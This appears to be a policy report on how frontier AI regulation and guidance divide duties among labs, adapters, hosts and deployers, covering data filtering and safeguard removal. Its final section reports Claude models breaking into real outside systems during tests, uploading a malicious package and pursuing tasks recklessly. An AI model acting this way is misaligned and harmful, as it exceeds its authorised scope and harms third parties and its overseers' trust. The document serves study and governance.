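The state laws apply to a frontier model in the same way whether its customers use it to write poetry or screen job applicants, but they are much less uniform across firms. Developers of models below the computing threshold have no duties under the main provisions. Developers above the threshold with revenues of $500 million or less must publish basic facts about each model and report serious incidents, but the fines in California and New York apply only to large developers. New York also exempts academic research at its universities.

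Most of this is deliberate. California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and acknowledged it might need another law if those companies' models became dangerous. But the revenue test leaves an odd gap, because a lab with billions of dollars from investors and no product to sell could train a frontier model and escape most of the duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test, which is based on spending, would cover such a lab.

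Letting each large developer write its own framework departs further from common rules. Two labs can obey the same law and still set different thresholds for a dangerous capability. A lab can also change its threshold if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Because the laws penalize a company for breaking its own framework, a cautious legal department has some reason to commit to less in it.

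Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, complains that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. It reports that over two years each of the three leading developers retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments. The Illinois audits only partly address this gap, because auditors must check the developer's compliance and assess its internal controls but don't have to judge whether the framework is good enough.

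The best defence of self-written frameworks is that nobody yet knows which tests a law should require. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main job of frontier regulation, at least for now, is to help the public and policymakers understand the risks, and published frameworks and incident reports help with that. A list of tests fixed by statute in 2025 might already look dated. This defence justifies a learning period, but it weakens if regulators learn what works and the duties stay the same.

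### What the laws require for models used only inside labs

The state laws cover internal use. A large developer's framework must address the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight, and the developer must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential, so outsiders have little chance to check the company's conclusions.

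Incident reporting is narrower. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would not automatically count as a "critical safety incident". If it hurt nobody and was not a catastrophe, the developer would have to report it only if the model had also deceived the developer to get around its controls or monitoring. The deception would have to materially increase catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it. According to the California State Assembly's later analysis, lawmakers had narrowed certain categories to incidents that result in harm. Companies therefore don't have to report every odd result, but a near miss, which may be the most useful warning, can also go unreported.

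Andrš argues that a company may have duties under the EU AI Act even for models it never releases.

### The White House accord and Amodei's proposals

The federal government has relied on commitments from the industry. Marketplace's *Regulating the tangled AI supply chain* (2026) reports that in late September 2026, technology executives at the White House signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which the industry would police itself. It adds that industry leaders seem to disagree about what a slowdown in AI development should look like.

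David Widder, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told Marketplace that he doubts the companies will police themselves, because chip designers, cloud providers and other big suppliers all gain when people use more AI, even though they compete for business. He compares the situation to Nike's response to child labour in its supply chain, which was roughly that it had told its contractor not to use it.

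Washington has also intervened more directly. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* says the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models based on criteria it hasn't specified. If that is right, labs already face something like a licensing system without published rules, and even labs that dislike regulation might prefer a statute that sets out what they have to show.

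In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation that would go well beyond the state laws. According to VandeHei and Allen's Axios column *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026), the plan includes mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators embedded in the labs. A lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. The wait would directly address a risk from using models inside the lab, for which the states mostly require paperwork. The power to block would let officials decide whether a lab's precautions were sufficient, which the state laws leave largely to the lab.

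### The charge of regulatory capture

VandeHei and Allen report that David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. The suspicion is reasonable on its face, since Amodei heads a leading lab and is proposing rules for all frontier developers. Several people who wrote the 2023 paper also worked at leading labs.

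One version of the charge is that large labs want rules so expensive that smaller rivals can't compete. The thresholds in the state laws remove much of this concern, because a start-up that trains a modest model, or builds a product on someone else's, has no frontier duties. They are less help to a company that is about to reach the frontier. A compulsory wait for every frontier lab might also help whichever labs were ahead to stay ahead.

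On the other hand, the leading labs would lose sales from any delay. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September the four biggest labs endorsed slower development, even if it reduced growth. That is some evidence against a purely selfish motive, but labs give up little by endorsing a slowdown until a law takes effect. Support for a specific bill with serious penalties would be more convincing.

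Another version of the charge is that labs want rules so mild that they change very little. The state laws give this somewhat more support. According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, amendments to the Illinois bill addressed concerns from Anthropic, among others, by clarifying who could carry out the audits, what they should include and how to protect proprietary information. Lawmakers also delayed the start by a year and stated that the bill gave private citizens no right to sue. But Republican senators and the state's emergency agency had also raised concerns, and clear terms may make an audit better. This version also fits Amodei's plan poorly, because embedded evaluators and a government veto are not mild measures.

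An article in Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, argues that every regulatory scheme risks capture, but that the right governance and supervision can limit it. The article proposes a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. Developers could appeal its enforcement decisions to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. This seems a better reply to Sacks than an appeal to anyone's good intentions, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks the government should write the rules itself.

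### Harms that arise in use

These rules leave out most of the harms people have experienced so far. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the three laws focus on the most severe harms and that only each state's attorney general can enforce them. None of them would help a job applicant rejected by a biased screening tool. The vendor and the retailer would normally have no duties, and the lab would not have to test for that kind of bias. The argument from leverage would support requiring the lab to test for it, since one correction could help applicants at many employers, but none of the three states has used the argument that way.

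Supporters can reply that they never meant these laws to be enough on their own. Anderljung and colleagues wanted frontier regulation to be part of a broader set of policies, alongside urgent action on the risks of existing systems. They also conceded that whether an output is harmful may depend almost entirely on context the developer cannot see. Ball and Ramakrishnan likewise leave room for some use-based rules and say nothing about how to regulate narrow systems, such as software that processes insurance claims.

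Ball and Ramakrishnan think the burden of broad use-based laws can outweigh their benefits. Their main example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that lawmakers considered until March 2025. It would have required impact assessments from developers, distributors and business users of AI that could materially affect people's access to jobs or services. They argue that a small business might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. By their own description, however, the bill exempted small businesses that used AI, so the example works only for a larger employer. They also acknowledge that a court might reject such a broad reading. More generally, they worry, plausibly, that employees will try fewer new uses of AI if each one needs approval from senior management.

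Even a law aimed at developers doesn't settle who caused a particular harm. The RAISE Act expressly preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person, entity or factor may be responsible. After a catastrophe, a court in New York could still have to work out what the developer did, what the vendor changed and how the customer used the resulting product.

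## Proposals that divide duties by role, model type and form of release

After an accident, a court has less to reconstruct if each firm's duties were written down beforehand. NIST, the Partnership on AI and a group of researchers led from the University of California, Berkeley, have each tried to set out such duties in voluntary guidance. Three researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, in Oxford, have instead advised legislators on how to treat firms that modify other people's models. All four proposals centre on the lab but also suggest what to ask of everyone else.

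### NIST's two drafts

The draft that the AI Alliance and SIIA objected to was NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), also called AI 800-1. It covered deliberate misuse, such as using a model to develop weapons, attack computer systems or make sexual images of children. It expressly left out bias and discrimination, so it would not help the applicants in the hiring example. NIST wrote it mainly for upstream developers because they do the most to determine what a model can do, who can use it and what safeguards it has. Downstream developers, deployers, auditors and government agencies also mattered but were "not the focus of this document".

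In January 2025 NIST published a second draft under the same title. *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* says that comments from more than 70 experts improved the draft, and the AI Alliance says that NIST adopted many of the Alliance's recommendations. Upstream developers are still the main audience, but NIST added a section with suggested steps for eight other groups. The second draft also limits the guidance to marginal risk, though NIST had already told developers in the first draft to compare a model's help with what a criminal could get from other tools.

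Both drafts set out seven objectives. The second draft directs most of the new groups to specific objectives. The table shows how this might work for a lab that expects its next model to be good at hacking.

| Objective | What the lab would do | Who else NIST directs to it |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Identify potential misuse risk** | Describe, say, a gang that wants to break into hospitals, the steps the model would help with, and how much it adds to the gang's existing tools | Evaluators and auditors; academics |
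| **2. Plan to manage misuse risk** | Decide which safeguards the expected abilities call for, and what to do if they prove inadequate | Nobody in particular |
| **3. Protect the model from unauthorised access** | Guard the weights against outside hackers and disloyal staff | Cloud companies and other compute providers |
| **4. Measure misuse risk** | Test the model's hacking ability, and have a red team try to get past the safeguards | Evaluators and auditors; academics |
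| **5. Mitigate misuse risk before deployment** | Add safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and consider changing or delaying the release if it is too high | Downstream developers and deployers; evaluators and auditors; academics |
| **6. Monitor and respond to misuse** | Look for accounts that behave like the gang's, and plan how to respond | Model hosting platforms; app stores and other distribution platforms; downstream developers and deployers; evaluators and auditors |
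| **7. Disclose risk management practices** | Publish test results and safeguards, report incidents, and tell downstream firms what precautions to take | Model hosting platforms; distribution platforms |

The two remaining groups are government agencies and the public. NIST gives them separate suggestions, such as studying sensitive risks in classified settings and reporting misuse. It also tells downstream developers and deployers to review all seven objectives "if necessary".

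NIST still wrote the detailed practices with labs in mind. Under Objective 5, it advises a vendor to estimate the risk that remains after adding safeguards, and to leave a margin of safety in case attackers learn new methods. This is sensible, but the estimate depends on the measurements in Objective 4, which the vendor may not be able to make. NIST says the vendor can start from what the lab tells it. The vendor's share of the work therefore depends heavily on how well the lab carries out Objective 7.

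In its second draft, NIST addressed more groups but in several places asked less of labs. It dropped the instruction to set, for each threat, a level of risk that the lab would not accept, and instead told labs to consider the risk in light of their own tolerances and the costs and benefits of safeguards. The first draft said that a lab might have to modify, delay or cancel a release, but the corresponding passage in the second leaves out cancelling. NIST had also called for red teams of independent outside experts, and now treats independence as one factor in choosing a team. In the first draft, it told labs to report on their risk management to independent people who could make any failings public. In the second, it asks labs to share this information mainly to advance the science of AI safety.

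NIST did not assign any of these demands to another firm, so on these points the second draft fails the test of naming who takes over the duties the lab no longer has. The draft is not weaker throughout, however, because it adds long appendices on measuring misuse risk and on chemical, biological and cyber threats. Under the draft, labs should also still adjust or halt development if they cannot protect a model whose safety depends on secrecy.

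The second draft fits open-weight models better than the first. The first already said that developers of models whose weights anyone could download should look for other ways to spot misuse and use what they learned in later releases. The second adds that they should keep a channel open for reports of misuse and work with hosting platforms against altered versions that people distribute to cause harm. It also suggests offering a model through an API before releasing the weights, to see what happens.

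It is unclear whether NIST finished the guidance. Comments on the second draft closed in March 2025. Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024), a company blog article updated in March 2026, still refers to a "draft guide" and describes it as active as of August 2025.

### The Partnership on AI's custom lists

The Partnership on AI is a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups. It released its guidance in October 2023 after working with more than 40 institutions. The working group included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, the Ada Lovelace Institute and other research bodies.

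The guidance is the most literal attempt to make advice depend on the type of model. On the website for *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, a lab answers two questions and receives a list drawn from 22 guidelines. The first question is how capable the model is:

- "Specialized" models do one narrow task with little potential for harm, such as generating music.
- "Advanced" models include chatbots, image generators, voice imitators and some scientific models.
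- "Frontier" models go significantly beyond the current state of the art.

A lab that is unsure should choose the higher category. The second question is whether the lab will release the weights, offer restricted access through an API or its own website, keep the model in-house, or release it for research.

A chatbot model that is good but not ahead of the field is classed as "advanced". For a lab with such a model, 19 of the 22 guidelines apply under both restricted access and open release. The headings are the same in both cases, but what the lab has to do under them differs.

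If the lab keeps the model behind an API, it should check who its customers are, limit how quickly they can send queries, filter content and keep testing these controls against jailbreaks. It should also monitor how people use the model. If something goes wrong, it can limit the model to certain uses, suspend it during repairs or retire it.

If the lab releases the weights, more of the work comes before release. Its red team should test whether further training could remove the safeguards. The lab should publish a licence that forbids harmful uses and build in safety features that users cannot easily remove. After release, it may be able to monitor little more than what users write in public forums and code repositories. It can stop hosting the model or change the licence, but according to the guidance, it effectively cannot shut down systems that others have built on the weights.

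This is roughly what critics of NIST's first draft wanted, since it doesn't ask open-weight developers to recall released models, which they cannot do. But one of its minimum requirements may be impossible to meet. In a later checklist for open releases, Partnership on AI says that research on safeguards that are hard to remove is still at a fairly early stage. A lab that took the requirement literally might have to wait for that research before releasing an advanced model.

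The lists vary much more at the extremes. An open music generator gets 10 guidelines. A frontier model with restricted access gets all 22, including one on developing and releasing the model in stages and another on writing a plan for tests and risk management before research begins. An open frontier model gets no list. Instead, the guidance advises the lab to start with staged, restricted access and to consider open release once it has shown that its safeguards are adequate.

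One criterion for the frontier category is out of date. A lab is supposed to consider that category if it lets a model carry out commands or act directly in the real world, even if the model meets none of the other criteria. This was unusual in 2023, but AI agents now do it routinely. Read literally, the guidance would advise against the immediate open release of many ordinary agents.

The website's list for frontier models that labs keep in-house also has a gap. It includes internal evaluation and red-teaming, but no guideline on incident reporting or on monitoring the model in use. The Hugging Face break-in shows why these omissions matter. Partnership on AI's *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* had already said in November 2024 that internal deployment may become more common and that internally deployed models need their own guidance.

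### Adding adapters, hosts and application developers

Public commenters on the 2023 guidance asked what firms other than labs should do. The Partnership and the code-sharing site GitHub held a workshop on this in April 2024. It led to *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024), which covers open-weight models and lists 15 measures for preventing, detecting and responding to harm. The paper addresses labs and three other groups: model adapters, which fine-tune or otherwise change a model; hosting services, which make models available; and application developers, which build products on them.

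Srikumar and colleagues illustrate the division with the example of fake sexual images of real people. The lab can screen its training data, and both the lab and the adapter can add filters that block such images. The hosting service can act against models tailored to produce them. The application developer can detect the images and let users report them, and social media platforms can then limit their spread. Srikumar and colleagues point out that incidents don't always pass through every firm in order, so which firm can help depends on the incident. Someone who runs an altered model at home, for example, may bypass both the hosting service and the application developer.

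The later checklist, which is meant to spread responsibility, goes further and names one or more primary actors for each measure, and often a secondary one. It still gives most of the responsibility to the lab, which is a primary actor for 12 of the 15 measures, including filtering training data and testing the model before release. Application developers are primary actors for six measures, hosting services for five, and adapters for only one, which is to add safety measures suited to their use.

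The small share for adapters is odd, because fine-tuning is one of the main ways to remove a model's safeguards. Adapters are secondary actors for seven other measures, so they should "consider, adapt, or support" them. An adapter could do very little and still meet that standard. Srikumar and colleagues expected adapters to need closer attention as that part of the industry matured. The checklist is also untidy in places, for instance listing hosting services as both primary and secondary actors for incident reporting.

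The map of the value chain includes deployers such as the retailer among "users", but none of the 15 measures is assigned to them.

The checklist describes the limits of each measure. A licence is hard to enforce once copies of the model are circulating, and it may drive people towards models with fewer restrictions. A hosting service can monitor how people use a model if it runs the model on its own computers, but not if it only offers downloads. Measures suited to a particular use can be too expensive for small developers.

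### Giving each task to whoever can do it

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) starts with what each organisation knows and can do, whereas NIST and the Partnership start with a list of roles. The profile adapts NIST's general framework for managing AI risk to foundation models. It is mainly for the labs that build the largest models, though downstream developers can use it too.

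One of its minimum steps is a rule for dividing work. An organisation should take responsibility for a task if either of these is true:

1. It has enough information or capability to do something constructive, or an opportunity to develop that capability.
2. It has substantially more information, capability or opportunity than others in the value chain.

This is more demanding than the principle that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed. A vendor could use that principle to justify doing nothing because the lab knew more, but the first condition still requires the vendor to act if it knows enough to be useful. Counting the opportunity to develop a capability also makes it harder for a firm to avoid work by never learning how to do it.

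The rule is less clear when two firms each have only part of what they need to fix a problem. Suppose the hiring tool gives low scores to applicants who have been out of work for several years. The vendor sees this in its tests but cannot tell whether its prompts or the lab's training is the cause. The lab could examine and retrain the model, but it has never seen the vendor's prompts or the pattern in the scores.

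Neither firm has substantially more information than the other, so neither is responsible under the second condition. The result under the first condition depends on how one describes the task. If the task is to find and fix the cause, neither firm can do it alone, so on a strict reading neither is responsible. If "constructive" action includes a partial step, such as sending the lab some examples, both are responsible. The broader reading is probably intended, because either firm could get the missing half by asking for it. But the rule does not specify who has to ask first, who pays for the investigation, or what happens if the lab isn't interested.

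It helps to split the testing between the vendor and the lab. The vendor could run pairs of résumés that differ only in the career break through its tool, and the lab could run the same pairs through the model without the vendor's software. If the penalty appears in both tests, the model is probably the source, but if it appears only in the vendor's test, the vendor should check its own prompts. A contract could make the vendor responsible for comparing the results. Barrett and colleagues also want labs to report known risk factors to downstream developers, so the vendor would know about them before testing.

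The rule is therefore good advice when both firms want to solve the problem, but it would not settle a dispute if they don't. The fight over evidence in the Workday case suggests that such disputes will be common.

The profile treats setting thresholds for unacceptable risk as a minimum step, and recommends checking them before major decisions to develop or release a model. It is firmer on this point than NIST's second draft, which also appeared in January 2025.

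### Rules for labs now, and for modifiers if necessary

The proposal by Williams and colleagues is narrower than the other three. They assume that governments will regulate labs, and consider what to do about firms that then modify the labs' models. They define a "downstream developer" as anyone who changes a model, whether by fine-tuning, scaffolding (adding software that lets it use tools or work through a task in several steps) or other means. They leave out firms that use a model as it is, such as the retailer.

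A modification can raise risk by making a model more capable or by weakening its safeguards, and it need not be malicious. A company that improves a model's chemistry for drug research, for instance, may also make it more useful to a poisoner. The company may also know too little about the original model to spot the danger. Williams and colleagues consider three responses:

- **Regulate downstream developers directly.** The law could require some of them to test a modified model for new dangerous capabilities and to report incidents. This puts the duty on the firm that made the change. But these developers range from individuals to large corporations, they are spread around the world and their number is growing. Legislators would have to decide which of them to cover, and the burden could fall hardest on small firms.
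- **Make labs limit the risks from modification.** The law could require labs to install certain safeguards and restrict some kinds of change. This keeps the number of regulated firms small. It would miss some risks, though, and if the lab's measures failed, the regulator might have no power over the firm that made the change. Labs might also play safe by forbidding useful modifications.
- **Add no new regulation for modification.** Governments could instead publish voluntary guidance or clarify how tort law, the law on compensation for harm, applies to downstream developers. This is the lightest option, and perhaps too weak.

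The proposal combines parts of all three approaches, in order. Governments should publish guidance for both labs and downstream developers now. When they regulate labs, they should include requirements on model modification. They should also monitor downstream developers and be ready to regulate some of them if those developers can still raise risk to an unacceptable level.

Williams and colleagues expect the rules on labs to be necessary because modification could otherwise undo the safeguards the law requires of them. Regulating a few labs can also reduce the risk from a very large number of modifiers, whom a regulator would struggle even to count. They hold direct rules on modifiers in reserve because those rules would greatly expand the scope of regulation, and nobody yet knows how much risk will remain once labs comply.

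That order makes sense for models behind an API, where the lab can refuse to fine-tune a model on dangerous material. It is less convincing for open-weight models. There, limiting modification means either using safeguards that resist further training, which are immature, or not releasing the weights. Those are the cases in which governments would be most likely to need the reserve rules, and also the ones in which the rules would be hardest to enforce. A law could reach a company that sells an altered model under its own name. It would do little about an anonymous person who uploads one from abroad. (The EU already has a rule of its own on modified models.)

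### One altered model under all four

Suppose someone downloads an open-weight image model, fine-tunes it to produce fake nudes of real people and posts the new version on a hosting site. Under NIST's second draft, the site should have terms of service that reduce misuse and a system for spotting violations, and the lab that released the original model should help the site deal with such versions. The Partnership's checklist makes the site the primary actor for moderating the models it hosts, and the lab the primary actor for filtering the training data. The rule in Barrett and colleagues' profile would make both responsible, since the site can remove the model and the lab could have made it harder to fine-tune in this way.

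Williams and colleagues would legally require the lab to make this kind of modification difficult, and would turn to regulating the people who modify models only if that failed. None of their three options focuses mainly on hosting sites, which is a weakness in this case because the site can act fastest.

| | What varies | Who is covered | What is binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **NIST's second draft** | Safeguards, with the model's marginal misuse risk and how the lab releases it; suggestions to others, with their role | Mainly upstream developers, with shorter advice for eight other groups, including deployers | Nothing |
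| **Partnership on AI** | The list of guidelines, with the model's capability and form of release; for open-weight models, also with the firm's role | Upstream developers; for open-weight models, also adapters, hosting services and application developers | Nothing |
| **Barrett and colleagues** | Each organisation's tasks, with its information, capability and opportunity to develop capability | Mainly upstream developers, though others in the chain can use the profile | Nothing |
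| **Williams and colleagues** | Duties, with whether a firm trains or modifies models and how much risk remains after the lab's safeguards | Upstream developers first, then some downstream developers if necessary | Rules on upstream developers, if governments adopt them; rules on downstream developers stay in reserve |

The four proposals base their demands largely on what a model can do, how the lab releases it and what each firm can do about the risk. None relies mainly on the final use, the subject of the AI Alliance's lunch example. That makes the proposals easier for a lab to follow, but they offer little guidance on harms that arise from an ordinary use, such as a hiring tool that treats some applicants unfairly.

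The three sets of guidance would also need work before a legislature could copy them into law, as SIIA feared might happen with NIST's. A statute would have to define an adapter's duties more precisely than to "consider, adapt, or support" a safeguard, and establish whether the lab is still liable if the adapter doesn't fulfill them.

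## Whether the danger lies in the model or in how it is used

Basing duties on what a model can do works better for some harms than for others. A model that can break into hospital networks is a worry in almost anyone's hands, while a model that scores résumés harms nobody until an employer acts on the scores. The table compares five kinds of harm.

| Harm | How much the setting changes the risk | What the lab can do | What others can do |
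|---|---|---|---|
| **Biased hiring** | A great deal | Test the model for bias and retrain it | The vendor can test the whole tool; the employer can review rejections |
| **Wrong medical advice** | A great deal | Make the model more accurate, or train it to decline | The app's developer can limit the questions it takes; a hospital can have clinicians check the answers |
| **Fraud** | Almost entirely | Look for suspicious accounts, if it hosts the model | Email and payment companies can stop the scam |
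| **Cyberattack** | Partly | Limit the model's hacking ability, or who can use it | Software makers and network owners can fix flaws |
| **Loss of control** | Partly | Train and test the model's conduct | Testers and deployers can limit what the model can reach |

### Hiring, medical advice and fraud

In hiring, the harm a biased score does can depend heavily on how the retailer uses it. If the retailer automatically rejects everyone below a cut-off, the score can cost an applicant the job. If a manager reads every application, the score may matter less, though Reed and colleagues warn that people who are supposed to check an AI's advice may start to approve it without scrutiny. The vendor is usually best placed to act first, since it can test the complete tool and rewrite the prompts. The lab's role becomes more important when tools from several vendors show the same bias.

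A wrong drug dose is wrong in any product, so the accuracy of medical advice is partly the lab's job. But a pharmacist would probably notice the mistake, while a worried parent might not. The right decision for the lab can also depend on the product. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data of small language models, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered models scored about ten times lower for correctness on common health questions, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

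The filtered models were also easier to train to refuse. After the same refusal training, the best version declined health questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no noticeable increase in refusals on other topics. A model that knows no medicine and declines to discuss it might suit a company selling a homework helper, but a hospital could hardly use it.

Fraud depends most on the setting, as Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example shows. A lab that hosts its model may notice an account that writes thousands of phishing emails, but if criminals run an open-weight model on their own computers, the defence falls to email companies, banks and the intended victims.

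People can also cheat an AI system. *Regulating AI Agents* describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, and employees talked Claude into steep discounts. A better model might have refused, but whoever set up the machine could also have capped the discounts.

The risk of cyberattacks depends on the setting in a narrower way, through who can use the model and how well the target is protected. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill whether someone wants to repair it or exploit it. A lab that keeps its weights private can restrict access to the model, but only software makers and network owners can fix the flaws.

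In a loss of control, a model acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it. The lab's training shapes this behavior, but the damage depends on what the model can access.

### What survives when another firm changes the model

The case for acting at the lab is much stronger if the lab's precautions still work after a vendor adapts the model, but many don't. Labs commonly train a model on a huge amount of text and only afterwards teach it to refuse harmful requests. *Understanding AI from the Inside (2026)*, a review, reports evidence that this later training often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities that are still there. Fine-tuning can weaken or remove the wrapper.

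A lab can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with language models of 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. The experiment had three main steps:

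1. A program searched the training documents for terms connected with biological threats. The strictest filter discarded every document with at least two of them, about 8% of the main training data. A milder version used a second AI model, for part of the data, to rescue documents that were probably harmless.
2. The researchers compared the filtered models with one trained on everything. Their questions covered biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. On the version of the test that made guessing hardest, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.
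3. The researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. The filtered models put up substantial resistance through as many as 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times better than safeguards added after training.

Filtering used less than 1% of the computing that went into training.

Another test is probably more relevant to an honest vendor. When the team fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopaedia text, the filtered ones still lacked the biology knowledge, but safeguards added after training quickly stopped working. A vendor adapting a model for an innocent job could therefore disable a lab's safeguard by accident, but would be much less likely to add knowledge that filtering had kept out. This is good evidence that some upstream measures remain effective downstream, though the models tested were far smaller than today's best.

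Later experiments suggest that labs can do better than discarding whole documents. Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest filtered model was only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods worked better with larger models.

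In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used medicine as the test subject, but actively suppressed medical knowledge while a model learned everything else. In a model with 1 billion parameters, restoring that knowledge took more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as it did after filtering alone.

The least encouraging result comes from models trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The filtering made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predicting features of viral proteins, and largely preserved their performance on other proteins. But fine-tuning restored almost all of the lost performance, and the computing cost only about $80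 even for the largest models. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100.

That estimate assumes the person already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model. O'Brien and colleagues expected the data to be the harder part. They used an existing research collection that had cost more than $200,000 to make, including its tests, and they thought truly dangerous material would be even harder to assemble. If they are right, a filter mostly stops people who lack expertise and does little against a well-funded weapons programme, but it would still be worth having. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2026)* includes keeping dangerous abilities away from novices among its aims, and recommends screening commercial DNA orders as well as filtering training data.

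Filtering has other limits. The models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, so a search tool might supply what filtering had removed. None of the defences the team tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise facts but not for tendencies such as using toxic language or going along with harmful requests. If so, it would do little to prevent biased hiring, fraud or loss of control.

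They suggest one use that combines both approaches. A lab that keeps its weights private could train a model without the dangerous knowledge, then let only trusted users connect the model to a database containing that knowledge. The lab would do all the work, but the protection would vary with the user.

### Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking skills

In October 2026 Moonshot, a Chinese lab, tried filtering on a much larger model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data before releasing the weights. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, an unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model solved 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. Filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, but the released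 model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3.

Part of the reason may be that Moonshot started filtering late, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. Moonshot removed cyber material from the training text and the practice tasks, as InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports, but it could not remove what the base model had already learned.

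Hacking is probably also harder to separate from useful skills. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management (2026)* lists this as an unsolved problem and gives offensive hacking and cyber defence as its example. Moonshot wanted to keep the model's programming ability, and did. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A model that understands software that well can presumably work out a good deal about how to attack it, even if it has seen few examples of attacks. The small drop is therefore weak evidence against filtering for biology, but it does suggest that a lab cannot easily sell a model that is excellent at programming but poor at hacking.

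Moonshot's more modest stated aim was to avoid extending what freely available models could do. It reported that a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test, so the cuts moved Kimi's score from above that rival's to below it. By a marginal-risk standard, Moonshot could call this a success.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) got a different answer on another test. It reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level, although neither model completed the hardest network. A regulator that used marginal risk would have to specify both the test and the comparison, or each lab could choose the ones that suited it.

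Once a model's weights are public, most of the remaining protection has to come from people other than its developer. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, and says the gap has broadly held. Software makers and network owners can use those months to find and fix flaws before everyone has the stronger tools. A use-based duty to keep software up to date, applied to hospitals for example, would therefore reduce the risk from open models, which no lab can recall.

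### The break-ins during Anthropic's tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which examines four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems. All four happened during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that come with Anthropic's products.

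In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public code library, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it could not abort its task.

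Anthropic first explained the access as a misunderstanding with its partner and, in July, treated the incidents largely as operational failures. The models had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. By September, the company thought it had relied too much on what the models wrote. It now also blamed the models for explaining away evidence that the systems were real and for pursuing their tasks recklessly.

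The investigators then varied the situation and the model separately, which makes the case unusually useful for this dispute. When they reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model generally continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was more responsive, and went ahead much less often when the investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. In a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

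People who favour duties on model developers can point out that the models behaved differently in the same setting. They can add that Anthropic had already found, in an April risk report, that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles. The configuration mistake also cannot explain a separate incident at AISI. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the testers there had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and that it took unauthorised actions online.

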